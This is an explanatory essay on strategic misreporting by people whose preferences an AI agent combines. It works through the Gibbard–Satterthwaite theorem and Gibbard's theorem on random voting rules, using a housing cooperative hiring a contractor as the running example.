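# Strategic Misreporting When Stated Preferences Steer an AI Agent's Actions

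## From describing opinions to acting on them

Strategic misreporting means misstating what one wants because one expects a better result than the truth would bring. A voter does it when she abandons a favourite who has little chance of winning and backs the less bad of two front-runners. A diner who likes mild curry does it when he asks for no chilli in a shared dish because he knows the others like it hot. Social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision, has dealt with the problem for more than fifty years. The problem now arises in artificial intelligence too, because developers are building language models into agents that not only write answers but also book, buy, schedule and sign on people's behalf. An agent that serves several people who disagree has to combine the preferences they report, and any of them may get a better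 result by misreporting their own.

### Disagreement in an answer

A chatbot has an easier job than an agent. If someone asks it whether a city should expand its car-free streets, it can present the case for a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions, or no change, and let the reader decide. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a language model can represent such disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question (the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views a public finds acceptable at a given time). A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from the perspective the user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population do.

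Wu and Bodhwani (2026) still use these names to sort the 70 works they survey in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Of the 70, 29 state both a form of pluralism and a real population to measure it against. Some of the 29 count more than once, which makes 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and only 4 for Overton. In their example about car-free streets, half the population wants a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. A distributional model should give the three answers in those proportions, while a model instructed to put people with limited mobility first should follow that priority coherently, regardless of its popularity.

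All this concerns what a model writes. Wu and Bodhwani grant that reducing many judgements to one can be useful "when a system must ultimately choose an action", and they treat learning what people believe as a separate task from deciding how to act on it. People have an incentive to misreport their opinions mainly when a system will act on them, though they may have one even when it only describes them.

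### Disagreement in an action

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, point out that an agent tracks a task over many steps, calls tools and delegates parts of the work to other components, so a conflict between the people it serves may need settling several times before there is any final output to inspect. In one of their examples, a patient has worsening chronic pain, must wait six weeks for a specialist appointment and cannot afford more time off work. Three thoughtful answers, one each on clinical risk, lost wages and the clinic's scarce appointments, would satisfy a pluralist reader, but they would not settle how to weigh these concerns when the patient has to decide what to do.

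Current models are poorly prepared for this task. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data and objectives that assume a single user. The interfaces they tested had no separate slots for different people, so they had to put everyone's requests into one user message with name labels. They gave 26 models three kinds of task: obeying the right person when instructions clashed, guarding confidential information, and finding a meeting time that suited everyone who had to attend. Leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. The test was easier than the problem considered here because the researchers had fixed in advance whose wishes should prevail. They left the general problem of combining preferences to future work. They also suspect that a model without an explicit rule for settling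 conflicts may side with whoever words a request most assertively, which would give users a reason to word their requests more forcefully.

The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. It pools the choices of many people who may well disagree. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF largely leaves open how to reconcile these disagreements.

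### A housing cooperative

We will use one example throughout. A housing cooperative with 25 members has given an AI agent two jobs. The agent must hire one of four contractors, Arden, Birch, Cole or Dunn, to renovate the building. It must also set the percentage of the yearly budget that goes to repairs, anywhere from 0 to 100. Ten members most want to hire Arden, nine Birch, four Cole and two Dunn. Each member also has an ideal percentage for repairs, and these differ widely.

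Each member is a *principal*. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents, defines a principal as an entity that an agent acts for and is accountable to. In that protocol every principal has at least one agent of their own, whereas the cooperative's 25 principals share one. A *report* is what a principal tells the agent about their preferences, whether or not it is true. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns all the reports into one action.

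The choice of voting rule can change the outcome even when the ballots stay the same. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C, and each option wins under a different rule. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices, elects A. Ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time and discards the narrowest majority if the majorities form a cycle, elects B.

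The cooperative's agent can keep only some of the chatbot's pluralism. It cannot imitate an Overton answer, because it has one contract to sign and four firms want it. It can follow one member's wishes faithfully, as a steerable model would, but someone must first choose the member. It can imitate distributional pluralism by drawing a contractor at random in proportion to support, so that Arden gets the job with probability 40%, Birch 36%, Cole 16% and Dunn 8%. This is equivalent to drawing one of the 25 ballots at random and hiring the favourite on it, a procedure that theorists call random dictatorship.

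The likeness is limited because a chatbot answers the same question thousands of times, while the cooperative renovates once. A chatbot's users collectively see roughly the full range of opinion, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may be a reason not to always give the same answer to a controversial question. The cooperative's single draw gives one group of members exactly what it wanted, and the outcome doesn't reflect how opinion was divided. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and signing a building contract looks like such a case.

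Because the budget is a number, it allows compromise, unlike the choice of firm. The agent can set it to the average of the 25 figures, which is called the *mean rule*, so that everyone's figure affects the result. This rule has its own problems, discussed below.

### Rankings, strengths and lotteries

Reports can carry different amounts of information. The simplest report on the contractors is a ranking from best to worst. Suppose two members, Ruth and Oskar, both rank Cole first, then Birch, Arden and Dunn. Their ballots are identical, but the strength of their preferences may differ. On a scale from 0 to 10, Ruth might value the four at 10, 7, 2 and 0, and Oskar at 10, 3, 2 and 0. Ruth would then be nearly content with Birch, while Oskar would be disappointed with anyone but Cole.

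Numbers of this kind are *utilities*, and they start to matter as soon as chance comes in. A *lottery*, in the sense that Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives the word, assigns each option a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

U(p) = Σ p(x) · U(x)

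For Ruth, the draw from the hat is worth 0.40 × 2 + 0.36 × 7 + 0.16 × 10 + 0.08 × 0, or 4.92. Suppose both members can instead choose between Birch for certain and a coin toss between Cole and Arden, which is worth 6 to each of them. Ruth chooses Birch, which is worth 7 to her, and Oskar chooses the toss, because Birch is worth 3 to him. The agent could not have predicted these different choices from any ranking of the four contractors.

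An agent may want to ask how strongly people feel, because a rule based only on rankings cannot distinguish a mild preference from a desperate one. But people can then exaggerate the strength of their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose model lets reports carry both strength and direction, therefore require that nobody can gain under a safe rule by inflating the strength of a report. They note that one way to achieve this is to record only which way a person would decide each question.

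### Misreports, mistakes and changes of mind

Suppose the agent hires whichever contractor most members rank first, and tosses a coin if two tie. If everyone is honest, Arden wins ten to nine, which is worth 2 to Ruth. If she alone misreports, ranking Birch first, Arden and Birch tie, and the coin toss is worth 4.5 to her. This is strategic misreporting, because she tells the agent something false to get a result she prefers. Oskar would also gain by doing this, though only half a point on his own scale.

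In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) called this strategic voting and set out to prove the conjecture that no significant voting system without an element of chance can rule it out. Other authors call it manipulation. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses that word as a technical term for strategically reporting one's preferences incorrectly, and the definition does not require malice. Ruth, for example, may think Birch is the better choice for everybody.

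On the budget, Ruth is tempted to misreport in a different way. Suppose her ideal share for repairs is 40, and the other 24 members report figures that average 65. Under the mean rule, an honest report of 40 gives a result of 64, while a report of 0 gives 62.4, which is closer to her ideal. This is *exaggeration*: she truthfully reports that she wants less than the others do, but overstates how low her ideal is. One exaggerated report can move the average more in a smaller group. Conitzer and colleagues describe three evaluators who score a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6 each. Her honest score would produce an average of 5, and a score of 0 would lower it to 4. Ruth's false ballot for Birch was not an exaggeration, because it reversed her real order of Cole and Birch.

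A rule is *strategy-proof* if no principal can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In Gibbard's 1977 version, for rules that take rankings and may use chance, honesty must do at least as well as any other ballot by the member's own true utilities:

U(result of the honest ballot) ≥ U(result of any other ballot)

The condition has to hold for every member, for every utility scale that fits that member's true ranking and for every combination of ballots from everyone else. Four contractors allow 24 different rankings, so 25 members can submit about 3 × 10^34 different sets of ballots. A single profitable lie in any one of them disqualifies the rule, even if that set of ballots is unlikely or nobody would notice the opportunity. This standard may well be too strict for practical use, but it provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on how clever or well informed the members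 are.

Not every false report is strategic. Much of the work on RLHF assumes that people choose with some noise. In the usual formula, a person who values one output one unit above another picks it only about 73% of the time, so she unintentionally misreports her preference in roughly a quarter of her answers. People can also be unsure what they want. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on kidney allocation in which participants became indecisive when their input had moral implications. People also change their minds, and then the new report is as true as the old one was.

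An agent that sees only the reports will struggle to tell these apart. Suppose Ruth reports 40 in March and 10 in May. Perhaps a surveyor has since found the roof to be sound, and she now wants to spend less. Perhaps she meant to type 100. Or perhaps she has found out what her neighbours reported and wants to lower the average. Wu and Bodhwani note that repeated observations can help separate lasting preferences from drift, and asking again would presumably catch the typing error. Neither helps much in the last case, because Ruth will give the same false figure as often as the agent asks, for as long as it benefits her, though a different rule could change her answer.

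The first question is whether any aggregation rule can remove the incentive to misreport, and what the group would lose by using it. The second is how that incentive changes as the stakes rise, meaning as the people reporting care more about which outcome occurs.

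## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Ruth's false ballot for Birch worked under a rule that counts only first choices, so a natural remedy is to count the whole ranking, as the Borda count does. With four options, it gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. Suppose the cooperative leaves the hiring to a committee of three, Mina, Tom and Petra, and the agent applies the Borda count to their ballots. Mina and Tom rank the firms Arden, Birch, Cole, Dunn. Petra ranks them Birch, Arden, Cole, Dunn. If all three vote honestly, Arden gets the job with 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points to Birch's 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.

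Petra can change this by reporting Birch, Cole, Dunn, Arden. Arden drops to 6 points, Birch stays at 7, and the agent hires her favourite. She reports her first choice truthfully but ranks Arden, its only serious rival, below two firms she thinks are worse. Shah uses the same three rankings, with two letters swapped, in *CSC304 Lecture 15* to show students that the Borda count is not strategy-proof.

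Mina and Tom could do the same to Birch. If all three members rank their favourite's rival last and move Cole and Dunn up, Arden and Cole tie at 6 points, and Birch and Dunn get 3 each. The job might then go to Cole, although every member prefers both Arden and Birch to Cole.

The count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century Frenchman. When a colleague raised the weakness with him, he replied that his scheme was "only intended for honest men", according to the textbook chapter *The Manipulability of Voting Systems*. The chapter also quotes the mathematician C. L. Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, who complained that voters tend to make an election "more of a game of skill than a true test" of what they want.

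Shah's course covers nine voting rules, including instant runoff and several that compare the options in pairs, and none of them is strategy-proof. In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson thought it unlikely that any voting procedure could make strategic voting pointless for everyone. Salles notes in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting* that they conjectured this "in passing", in the first pages of a paper on a different question. They proved a similar result only for a class of procedures they called majority games.

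Gibbard published the first general proof in 1973. Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, had reached the result independently in his doctoral thesis of the same year. He then read Gibbard's proof and wrote a longer paper, which circulated in October 1974 as *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* and appeared in a journal in 1975.

### The exact statement

The theorem concerns rules that choose one winner from a finite list of options. Each principal submits a strict ranking of the options, meaning one without ties, and may hold and report any such ranking. The submitted rankings determine the winner, with no randomness. At least three options can win, each under some combination of rankings.

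Every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, meaning that the same principal's favourite among the options that can win always wins, however the others vote.

Eichinger (2009), in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, states the 1975 version as an "if and only if", and the other direction, that a dictatorial rule gives no one a reason to lie, is easy to show. Suppose the cooperative's agent always hires the firm that Ruth ranks first and ignores the other 24 ballots. Ruth gets her favourite by being honest. The other 24 people gain nothing by lying, but only because their reports have no effect. Ruth is a "dictator" in the technical sense, which doesn't require her to have sought this power or even to know that she has it.

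The theorem depends on each of its conditions. If the agent hires Arden whatever the ballots contain, only one firm can ever win, so nobody can gain by lying and nobody is a dictator. If members' preferences follow a pattern that excludes some rankings, as they may on the budget, rules other than dictatorship can be strategy-proof. The theorem also does not cover drawing a ballot at random. Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, remarks that random rules "don't count" here, although they might be strategy-proof in their own way.

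The ban on chance also rules out breaking ties with a coin toss, as the agent did when Ruth switched her vote from Cole to Birch. If the agent breaks ties alphabetically instead, Ruth can no longer help Birch when Arden leads by ten votes to nine, because her vote only creates a tie, which Arden wins. But if one of Dunn's two supporters had preferred Birch, honest ballots would have given Arden and Birch ten votes each. Arden would win that tie, so Ruth could get Birch the job by switching her vote. By the theorem, any such change to the rule still leaves some situation in which a voter can gain by misreporting, unless it creates a dictator or reduces the number of possible winners below three.

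The requirement that preferences be strict is the least important condition. Gibbard's version allows people to be indifferent between options, and a strategy-proof rule still has to be dictatorial. But when indifference is allowed, a dictatorial rule may not be strategy-proof. If a dictator likes Arden and Birch equally and the rule lets the other members choose between them, those members may have a reason to lie at each other's expense.

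### Why a strategy-proof rule must have a dictator

The theorem has many proofs. Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives one that fits on a few pages and needs no advanced mathematics. He starts with a strategy-proof rule under which each option can win, and identifies the dictator. The argument below applies his proof to the cooperative, with all 25 members voting on the four firms.

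The first step is to show that the rule is *monotonic*. Suppose Arden wins with some set of ballots. Some members then change their ballots, but each still ranks Arden above every firm they ranked below it before. Under a monotonic rule, Arden must still win.

Strategy-proofness implies this. Suppose one member, Petra, makes such a change and the winner switches from Arden to Birch. If her old ballot ranked Birch above Arden, a person who truly held the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If it ranked Arden above Birch, her new ballot does too, because Arden lost no ground, so a person who truly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. Both cases contradict strategy-proofness, so Arden still wins after Petra's change. The same reasoning applies to the other members one at a time.

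The Borda count fails this test. Petra ranked Birch first on both ballots, so switching from the false ballot to the honest one moved no firm above Birch. Yet Birch won with the false ballot and lost with the honest one. The Borda result depends on how many firms a voter ranks between Birch and Arden, and Petra exploited that.

The next step is to prove *unanimity*, which means that a firm everyone ranks first must win. Arden can win, so there is some set of ballots with which it does. If we move Arden to the top of every ballot, it still wins, because every firm that was below it is still below it. If we then rearrange the other firms in any way, Arden still wins for the same reason.

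To find the dictator, we put the members in a fixed order and start them all with the ballot Arden, Cole, Dunn, Birch. Arden wins by unanimity. We then move Birch up the first member's ballot one place at a time. Arden keeps winning as long as Birch is below it. When Birch passes Arden, the winner must be either Arden or Birch. If Cole won after the swap, for example, then Cole would also have won before it, because undoing the swap moves no firm above Cole, but we know that Arden won before the swap.

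If Arden still wins, we do the same with the second member's ballot, then the third's, and so on. Once Birch is at the top of every ballot, it has to win, again by unanimity. So some member's swap changes the winner from Arden to Birch. We call her the pivotal member. So far, we have shown that she decides the outcome for only one arrangement of everyone else's ballots. The rest of the proof extends her power to every arrangement. The table shows the six sets of ballots it uses, with each firm's initial in order of preference.

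| Set | Members before her | Pivotal member | Members after her | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B A C D | A B C D | A C D B | Arden |
| 2 | B A C D | B A C D | A C D B | Birch |
| 3 | B C D A | B A C D | C D A B | Birch |
| 4 | B C D A | A B C D | C D A B | Arden |
| 5 | C D B A | A C B D | C D A B | Arden |
| 6 | C D B A | A C B D | C D B A | Arden |

Sets 1 and 2 are the ballots just before and just after the pivotal member's swap.

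In set 3, the other members have moved Arden down. Those before her now rank it last, and those after her rank it third, just above Birch. No option has overtaken Birch on any ballot since set 2, because Birch is still first on the earlier members' ballots and was already last on the later members' ballots, so Birch still wins.

In set 4, the pivotal member puts Arden back above Birch. Nothing else has changed since set 3, so the winner must be Arden or Birch. If Birch won, it would also win with set 1, because everything a member ranks below Birch in set 4 is still below Birch in set 1. But Arden wins with set 1, so Arden wins with set 4 too, even though nobody except the pivotal member ranks it higher than third.

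In set 5, Cole moves above Birch on every ballot that had ranked Cole below Birch. Arden's position relative to the other firms doesn't change on any of the 25 ballots, so Arden still wins.

In set 6, the members after the pivotal member swap Arden and Birch, which puts Arden last on every ballot except hers. Again, only Arden or Birch can win. Suppose Birch won. Everyone already ranks Cole above Birch, so moving Cole to the top of the pivotal member's ballot would put no new candidate above Birch, and Birch would still win. But Cole would then be first on all 25 ballots, so by unanimity Cole would have to win. Birch therefore cannot win with set 6, so Arden does.

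Arden therefore wins with one member in favour and 24 ranking it last. Those 24 members cannot rank Arden any lower by changing their ballots, so it wins whenever the pivotal member ranks it first, whatever everyone else reports.

The choice of Arden was arbitrary, so by the same argument someone has this power for each of Birch, Cole and Dunn. The same person must have it for all four contractors. If Ruth could always secure Arden and Oskar could always secure Birch, they would have to hire both whenever Ruth ranked Arden first and Oskar ranked Birch first. That person therefore always gets her first choice.

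Reny's argument assumes that all four firms can win. If Dunn can never win, perhaps because it has no insurance, Satterthwaite's paper supplies the missing step. Under a strategy-proof rule, changing Dunn's position on the ballots does not affect the result, so Dunn can be removed and the argument applied to the other three firms.

Reny set out this proof beside an almost identical proof of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow's theorem is about combining individual rankings of at least three options into a group ranking. It shows that only a dictatorship can both rank one option above another whenever everyone does and compare any two options using only how people rank those two. Gibbard's 1973 proof relied on Arrow's theorem, while Satterthwaite's contained a direct argument. Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from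 Arrow's in a formal language that a computer can check line by line, so an undetected error in the reasoning is very unlikely.

### Where the third option comes in

Cole is not essential to the proof until sets 5 and 6, where everyone prefers it to Birch. Only this preference stops Birch from winning when 24 members put Arden last.

With only Arden and Birch on the ballot, the proof gets no further than identifying the pivotal member. Under majority rule with 25 voters, she is the thirteenth on the list, and her vote decides the outcome once the first twelve have switched to Birch. But she has no power when the other 24 agree, and without a third firm like Cole, no step in the proof can give her any.

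Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof. A member who prefers Arden can lie only by voting for Birch, which either changes nothing or makes Birch win. A rule that hires Arden only if it gets two thirds of the votes is also strategy-proof, because an extra vote for a firm never hurts it.

This exception does not cover a large choice broken into several small ones. If the agent holds a vote between Arden and Birch and then a vote between the winner and Cole, each round has two options, but the whole procedure has three possible results, so the theorem applies to it. The three rankings that Salles uses to explain the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle, provide an example. Mina ranks the firms Arden, Birch, Cole; Tom ranks them Birch, Cole, Arden; and Petra ranks them Cole, Arden, Birch. If everyone votes honestly, Arden beats Birch in the first round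 and then loses to Cole, Mina's last choice. If Mina votes for Birch in the first round, Birch wins that round and then beats Cole, so she gets her second choice.

The exception therefore helps only if the question has two possible answers, or if someone reduces it to two without using the members' reports. To use it, the cooperative would have to exclude two of the four contractors before anyone voted, and members who wanted one of those two might well object.

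### Scores, free text and conversation

An agent that can read and talk doesn't need to ask for rankings, but Gibbard's 1973 paper shows that the theorem still applies to richer reports, for any procedure without chance. His main result is about what he called *game forms*, in which each person picks an action from a set and the combination of actions determines an outcome. An action could be submitting a ranking, giving scores, writing a paragraph or answering questions.

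In *Allan Gibbard*, a close reading of Gibbard's paper, Vlek (2009) points out that a game form does not specify which action would be honest. This point is useful for free text, because if Ruth writes "I could live with Birch", it is hard to say whether that is a true report of a 7 out of 10. Gibbard avoided the problem by asking whether people have a *dominant* action, one that serves them at least as well as any other no matter what everyone else does. He called a game form straightforward if each person has a dominant action for every ranking of the outcomes they might hold. He then proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, someone who can force any of the outcomes by her own choice of action.

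This follows from the theorem about rankings. Suppose a procedure were straightforward. The agent could then ask each member for a ranking and carry out the dominant action for that ranking on her behalf, which would turn the procedure into an ordinary rule on rankings. The rule would be strategy-proof, because a member who lied about her ranking would only cause the agent to take some action other than her best one. It would also keep all the possible outcomes. If some combination of actions leads to Cole, and everyone wants Cole most, then switching the members to their dominant actions one at a time cannot change the result. Since the rule would meet both conditions, the theorem implies that it has a dictator.

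The dictator of the rule on rankings also controls the original procedure. Suppose she wants Cole and takes her dominant action for that preference, but the others manage to bring about Birch. If Birch were the favourite of all the others, their dominant actions would also bring about Birch. But then the rule on rankings would pick Birch even though its dictator wants Cole, which is impossible.

For example, suppose the agent asks for whole-number scores from 0 to 10, adds them up and hires the firm with the highest total. Ruth still values Cole at 10, Birch at 7, Arden at 2 and Dunn at 0. The table gives two sets of totals that the other 24 members might produce, with Dunn far behind in both.

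| Firm | Others' total, case 1 | With Ruth's honest scores | Others' total, case 2 | With Ruth's honest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 140 | 142 | 144 | 146 |
| Birch | 138 | 145 | 138 | 145 |
| Cole | 132 | 142 | 130 | 140 |

In case 1 her honest scores get her Birch, but she could get Cole, her favourite, by giving Cole 10 and the other firms 0. In case 2 she cannot get Cole, and her honest scores get her Arden, but she could get Birch by giving Arden 0. To get the best available result, she must give Birch 3 or less in case 1 and 7 or more in case 2. No single set of scores does both, so her best report depends on what she expects the others to report.

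A conversation works the same way, although the actions are harder to write down. Vlek notes that the choices in a game form can be contingency plans, so a member's action can be a complete plan for how to reply to anything the agent might ask. If a language model runs without random sampling, the same conversations always lead to the same contract. The firm it hires is then a function of what the members say, however sophisticated the model is. If at least three firms can get the job and no member can dictate the choice, then for at least one member, with some preferences, no way of talking to the model is best regardless of what the others tell it. A different theorem covers models that sample at random.

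Making the agent more suspicious does not help either. It could learn that members exaggerate and discount strong language, but members who know about the discount can allow for it when they choose their words. The agent could also offer to do the strategic thinking for them, by taking each member's true ranking and working out the most effective ballot. Members would still have to think strategically, because some of them would get a better ballot by giving the agent a false ranking.

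If the agent could learn what each member truly wanted from evidence that members cannot influence, it would not need their reports. Ordinary behaviour is not evidence of this kind once people know that the agent is watching. A member who expects her choices of tradesmen to count in the next renovation has a reason to choose them with that in mind, so the choices become part of her report.

### What the theorem leaves open

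The theorem shows that an opportunity to manipulate exists, but very little about how much it matters. *The Geometry of Manipulation*, a paper on a quantitative version of the theorem, uses "manipulation point" for a set of ballots at which some voter could gain by misreporting. The original theorem guarantees at least one such point for any rule that meets its conditions and has no dictator. A rule with a single manipulation point and a rule with manipulation points at half of all possible sets of ballots both count as manipulable under the theorem, though an agent's designer would surely prefer the first.

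The theorem also does not establish how much a person gains by lying, because a ranking does not show how strongly they prefer one option to another. Petra's lie counts as a gain whether she values Birch and Arden at 10 and 9 or at 10 and 1.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether anyone will try to manipulate a vote. Petra's lie was safe because she knew how Mina and Tom would vote. Suppose Tom had ranked the firms Cole, Arden, Dunn, Birch. Honest ballots would then have given the job to Arden, Petra's second choice, but her false ballot would have given it to Cole, her third. Vlek stresses that a manipulable rule does not give people a chance to manipulate it at every vote, and lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons they may not do so. She quotes a philosophy handbook's remark that this ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence".

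How much the members know about each other's preferences depends partly on the agent. Twenty-five neighbours who report to the agent in private may have only a vague idea of each other's rankings. If the agent shows them a running total while the vote is open, they have most of the information they need to misreport strategically.

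## Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover rules that use chance, and some of these rules are strategy-proof without giving one person all the power. The hiring committee illustrates two such rules. Mina and Tom rank the firms in the order Arden, Birch, Cole, Dunn, and Petra ranks them Birch, Arden, Cole, Dunn.

Under *random dictatorship*, the agent draws one of the three ballots at random and hires the firm at the top of it. Arden gets the job with probability 2/3 and Birch with probability 1/3. Petra cannot improve on this by lying. Her ballot has an effect only if the agent draws it, and then an honest ballot gets her Birch, her favourite. If she puts Arden first, she gives up her one chance in three of getting Birch. If she keeps Birch first and moves Arden to the bottom, nothing changes, although the same lie got Birch hired under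 the Borda count. Lying still wouldn't help her if the members had unequal chances of being drawn, as long as the agent fixed those chances before seeing the ballots.

Under the second rule, the agent draws two of the four firms at random and hires the one a majority prefers. Arden wins all three of its pairs, Birch beats Cole and Dunn, and Cole beats Dunn. Since there are six possible pairs, the probabilities of being hired are 1/2 for Arden, 1/3 for Birch, 1/6 for Cole and 0 for Dunn. Lying about the order of two firms changes the result only if the agent draws those two and the other members are split, and then the liar gets the firm she likes less.

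This rule is also strategy-proof, but it gives Cole the job one time in six, even though all three members rank Cole below both Arden and Birch.

Gibbard opened his 1977 paper with these two rules and a third that tosses a coin to choose between them. For the committee, the third rule gives Arden a 7/12 chance, Birch 1/3 and Cole 1/12. He called all three rules "unattractive" and then proved that every strategy-proof rule that turns rankings into a lottery is built in much the same way.

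### When one lottery is better than another

Under Gibbard's definition, a rule is strategy-proof if no member can raise her expected utility by misreporting, for any utilities that fit her true ranking. An equivalent test needs no utilities. For Petra, it uses three probabilities: that Birch gets the job, that Birch or Arden does, and that any firm except Dunn does. If her honest ballot makes each of the three at least as high as any other ballot would, she has no reason to lie under any utilities that fit her ranking. Economists say that the honest lottery *stochastically dominates* the others.

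If a false ballot does better on even one of the three, some scale of values that fits the voter's ranking makes the lie worthwhile. Suppose an honest ballot gives Birch 50% and Arden 10%, while a false one gives Birch 10% and Arden 60%. The lie makes Birch less likely but raises the chance of getting either Birch or Arden from 60% to 70%. If Petra values Birch at 10, Arden at 9.9 and the others at almost nothing, she gains by lying. The agent sees only her ranking and cannot rule out these values, so a strategy-proof rule must give her no reason to lie even if she holds them.

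### Unilateral and duple rules

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule that turns rankings into a lottery is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A *unilateral* rule depends on only one member's ballot. A *duple* rule can select only from two options fixed in advance. The agent could therefore produce the same probabilities by drawing one rule from a list of unilateral and duple rules, with chances that don't depend on the ballots, and applying it.

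For the committee, random dictatorship is a mixture of three unilateral rules, each with probability 1/3. Drawing a pair and taking a vote is a mixture of six duple rules, each with probability 1/6.

Unilateral rules include more than dictatorships. For example, the agent could hire Ruth's first choice with probability 60%, her second with 30% and her third with 10%. She has no reason to lie, because ranking a worse firm above a better one would only give the worse firm the larger probability. A duple rule can also require more than a simple majority. For example, the agent could hire Arden if at least two thirds of the members prefer it to Birch, and Birch otherwise.

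Some mixtures of unilateral and duple rules are not strategy-proof. For example, an agent that always hires Ruth's *second* choice is using a unilateral rule, and Ruth should rank her favourite second. Gibbard's full theorem therefore adds two conditions. A rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules that all meet both conditions.

- A rule is *nonperverse* if moving a firm up a ballot never lowers its probability. The second-choice rule fails here.
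- A rule is *localized* if a member who reorders her top few firms among themselves, or reorders the rest among themselves, leaves the total probability of the top group unchanged.

Modern statements often leave these conditions out. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, say in a footnote that they define unilateral and duple rules to be strategy-proof, which makes the shorter statement correct.

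### Why the theorem holds

Gibbard first showed that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is localized and nonperverse. Any change to a ballot amounts to a series of swaps between neighbouring firms, so it is enough to consider one swap at a time. Under a localized rule, a swap can move probability only between the two firms involved. If Petra swaps Arden and Cole on her ballot, Birch stays first, so its probability does not change. Birch, Arden and Cole remain the top three, so their total probability does not change, and neither does Dunn's.

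The Borda count breaks this condition. Suppose the agent settles ties with a coin toss. With Petra's honest ballot, Arden beats Birch by 8 points to 7. If she swaps Arden and Cole, Arden drops to 7 points, and Birch's probability of winning rises from 0 to 1/2 even though Petra hasn't moved Birch. She gains by lying because of this side effect.

Without side effects, Petra cannot gain by lying. She can turn her true ranking into any false one through a series of swaps that each lift a firm above one she truly prefers. If the rule is localized and nonperverse, each swap either changes nothing or moves probability from the firm she prefers to the one she likes less.

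The next step is to check whether the effect of one member's swap depends on another member's ranking. Suppose Petra lifts Birch above Arden, and this moves 10 percentage points from Arden to Birch. If Tom swaps Cole and Dunn, he cannot change Birch's probability, either before or after Petra's swap, so her swap still adds 10 points to Birch. The same is true if Tom swaps Arden and Cole. If he swaps Birch and Cole instead, he cannot change Arden's probability, so Petra's swap still takes 10 points from Arden, and Birch must gain them.

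The effect of Petra's swap can therefore depend only on her own ballot and on which of the other members prefer Birch to Arden. Most familiar voting rules violate this condition. In an ordinary vote on first choices, for example, whether Petra backs Arden or Birch makes no difference if Cole is far ahead of both.

Gibbard then showed that the effect is always the sum of two amounts. One depends only on Petra's own ballot, and the other only on how the members rank Arden against Birch. Amounts of the first kind combine into a unilateral rule for each member, and amounts of the second kind into a duple rule for each pair of firms.

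Gibbard isolated Petra's unilateral part by comparing each firm's probability under her ballot with its probability if she moved that firm to the bottom. He took the smallest difference that any combination of the others' ballots could produce. Under the third rule above, Petra's first place adds 1/6 to Birch's probability whatever the others report, because the coin selects random dictatorship half the time and the agent then draws her ballot a third of the time. When the coin selects a pair vote instead, she adds nothing if Mina and Tom agree about every pair, so her unilateral part is a probability of 1/6 for her favourite. The three members' parts add up to 1/2, and the six pair votes, at 1/12 each, make up the rest.

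Some rules also guarantee a firm some probability of being chosen, even if everyone ranks it last. That guaranteed probability doesn't depend on any ballot, so Gibbard could count it as unilateral.

### What unanimity removes

Even if all three members rank Arden first, drawing a pair may give the job to another firm, which is hard to defend. A unanimity condition rules this out, and with at least three options, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that satisfy it.

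The proof is short given the theorem. Suppose the mixture includes a duple rule that chooses between Cole and Dunn. If everyone ranks Arden first, unanimity requires the agent to hire Arden for certain, but this duple rule would hire Cole or Dunn, so it must have probability zero. The same argument applies to every other pair, because with three or more firms at least one is outside the pair.

That leaves unilateral rules. One such rule might depend only on Petra's ballot. If all the members rank Birch first, unanimity requires the rule to select Birch. Because the rule ignores the other ballots, it must also select Birch whenever Petra ranks Birch first, even if everyone else ranks it last. The same is true of every other firm, so this part of the mixture makes Petra a dictator. A mixture of such parts is a random dictatorship.

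Gibbard's paper states this corollary, which he credited to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, with a condition that looks stronger than unanimity. The condition, called *ex post Pareto optimality*, requires that an option get no probability if everyone ranks some other option above it. Requiring only unanimity doesn't admit any more rules, because the argument above needs only unanimity, and a random dictatorship never hires a firm that everyone ranks below some other firm.

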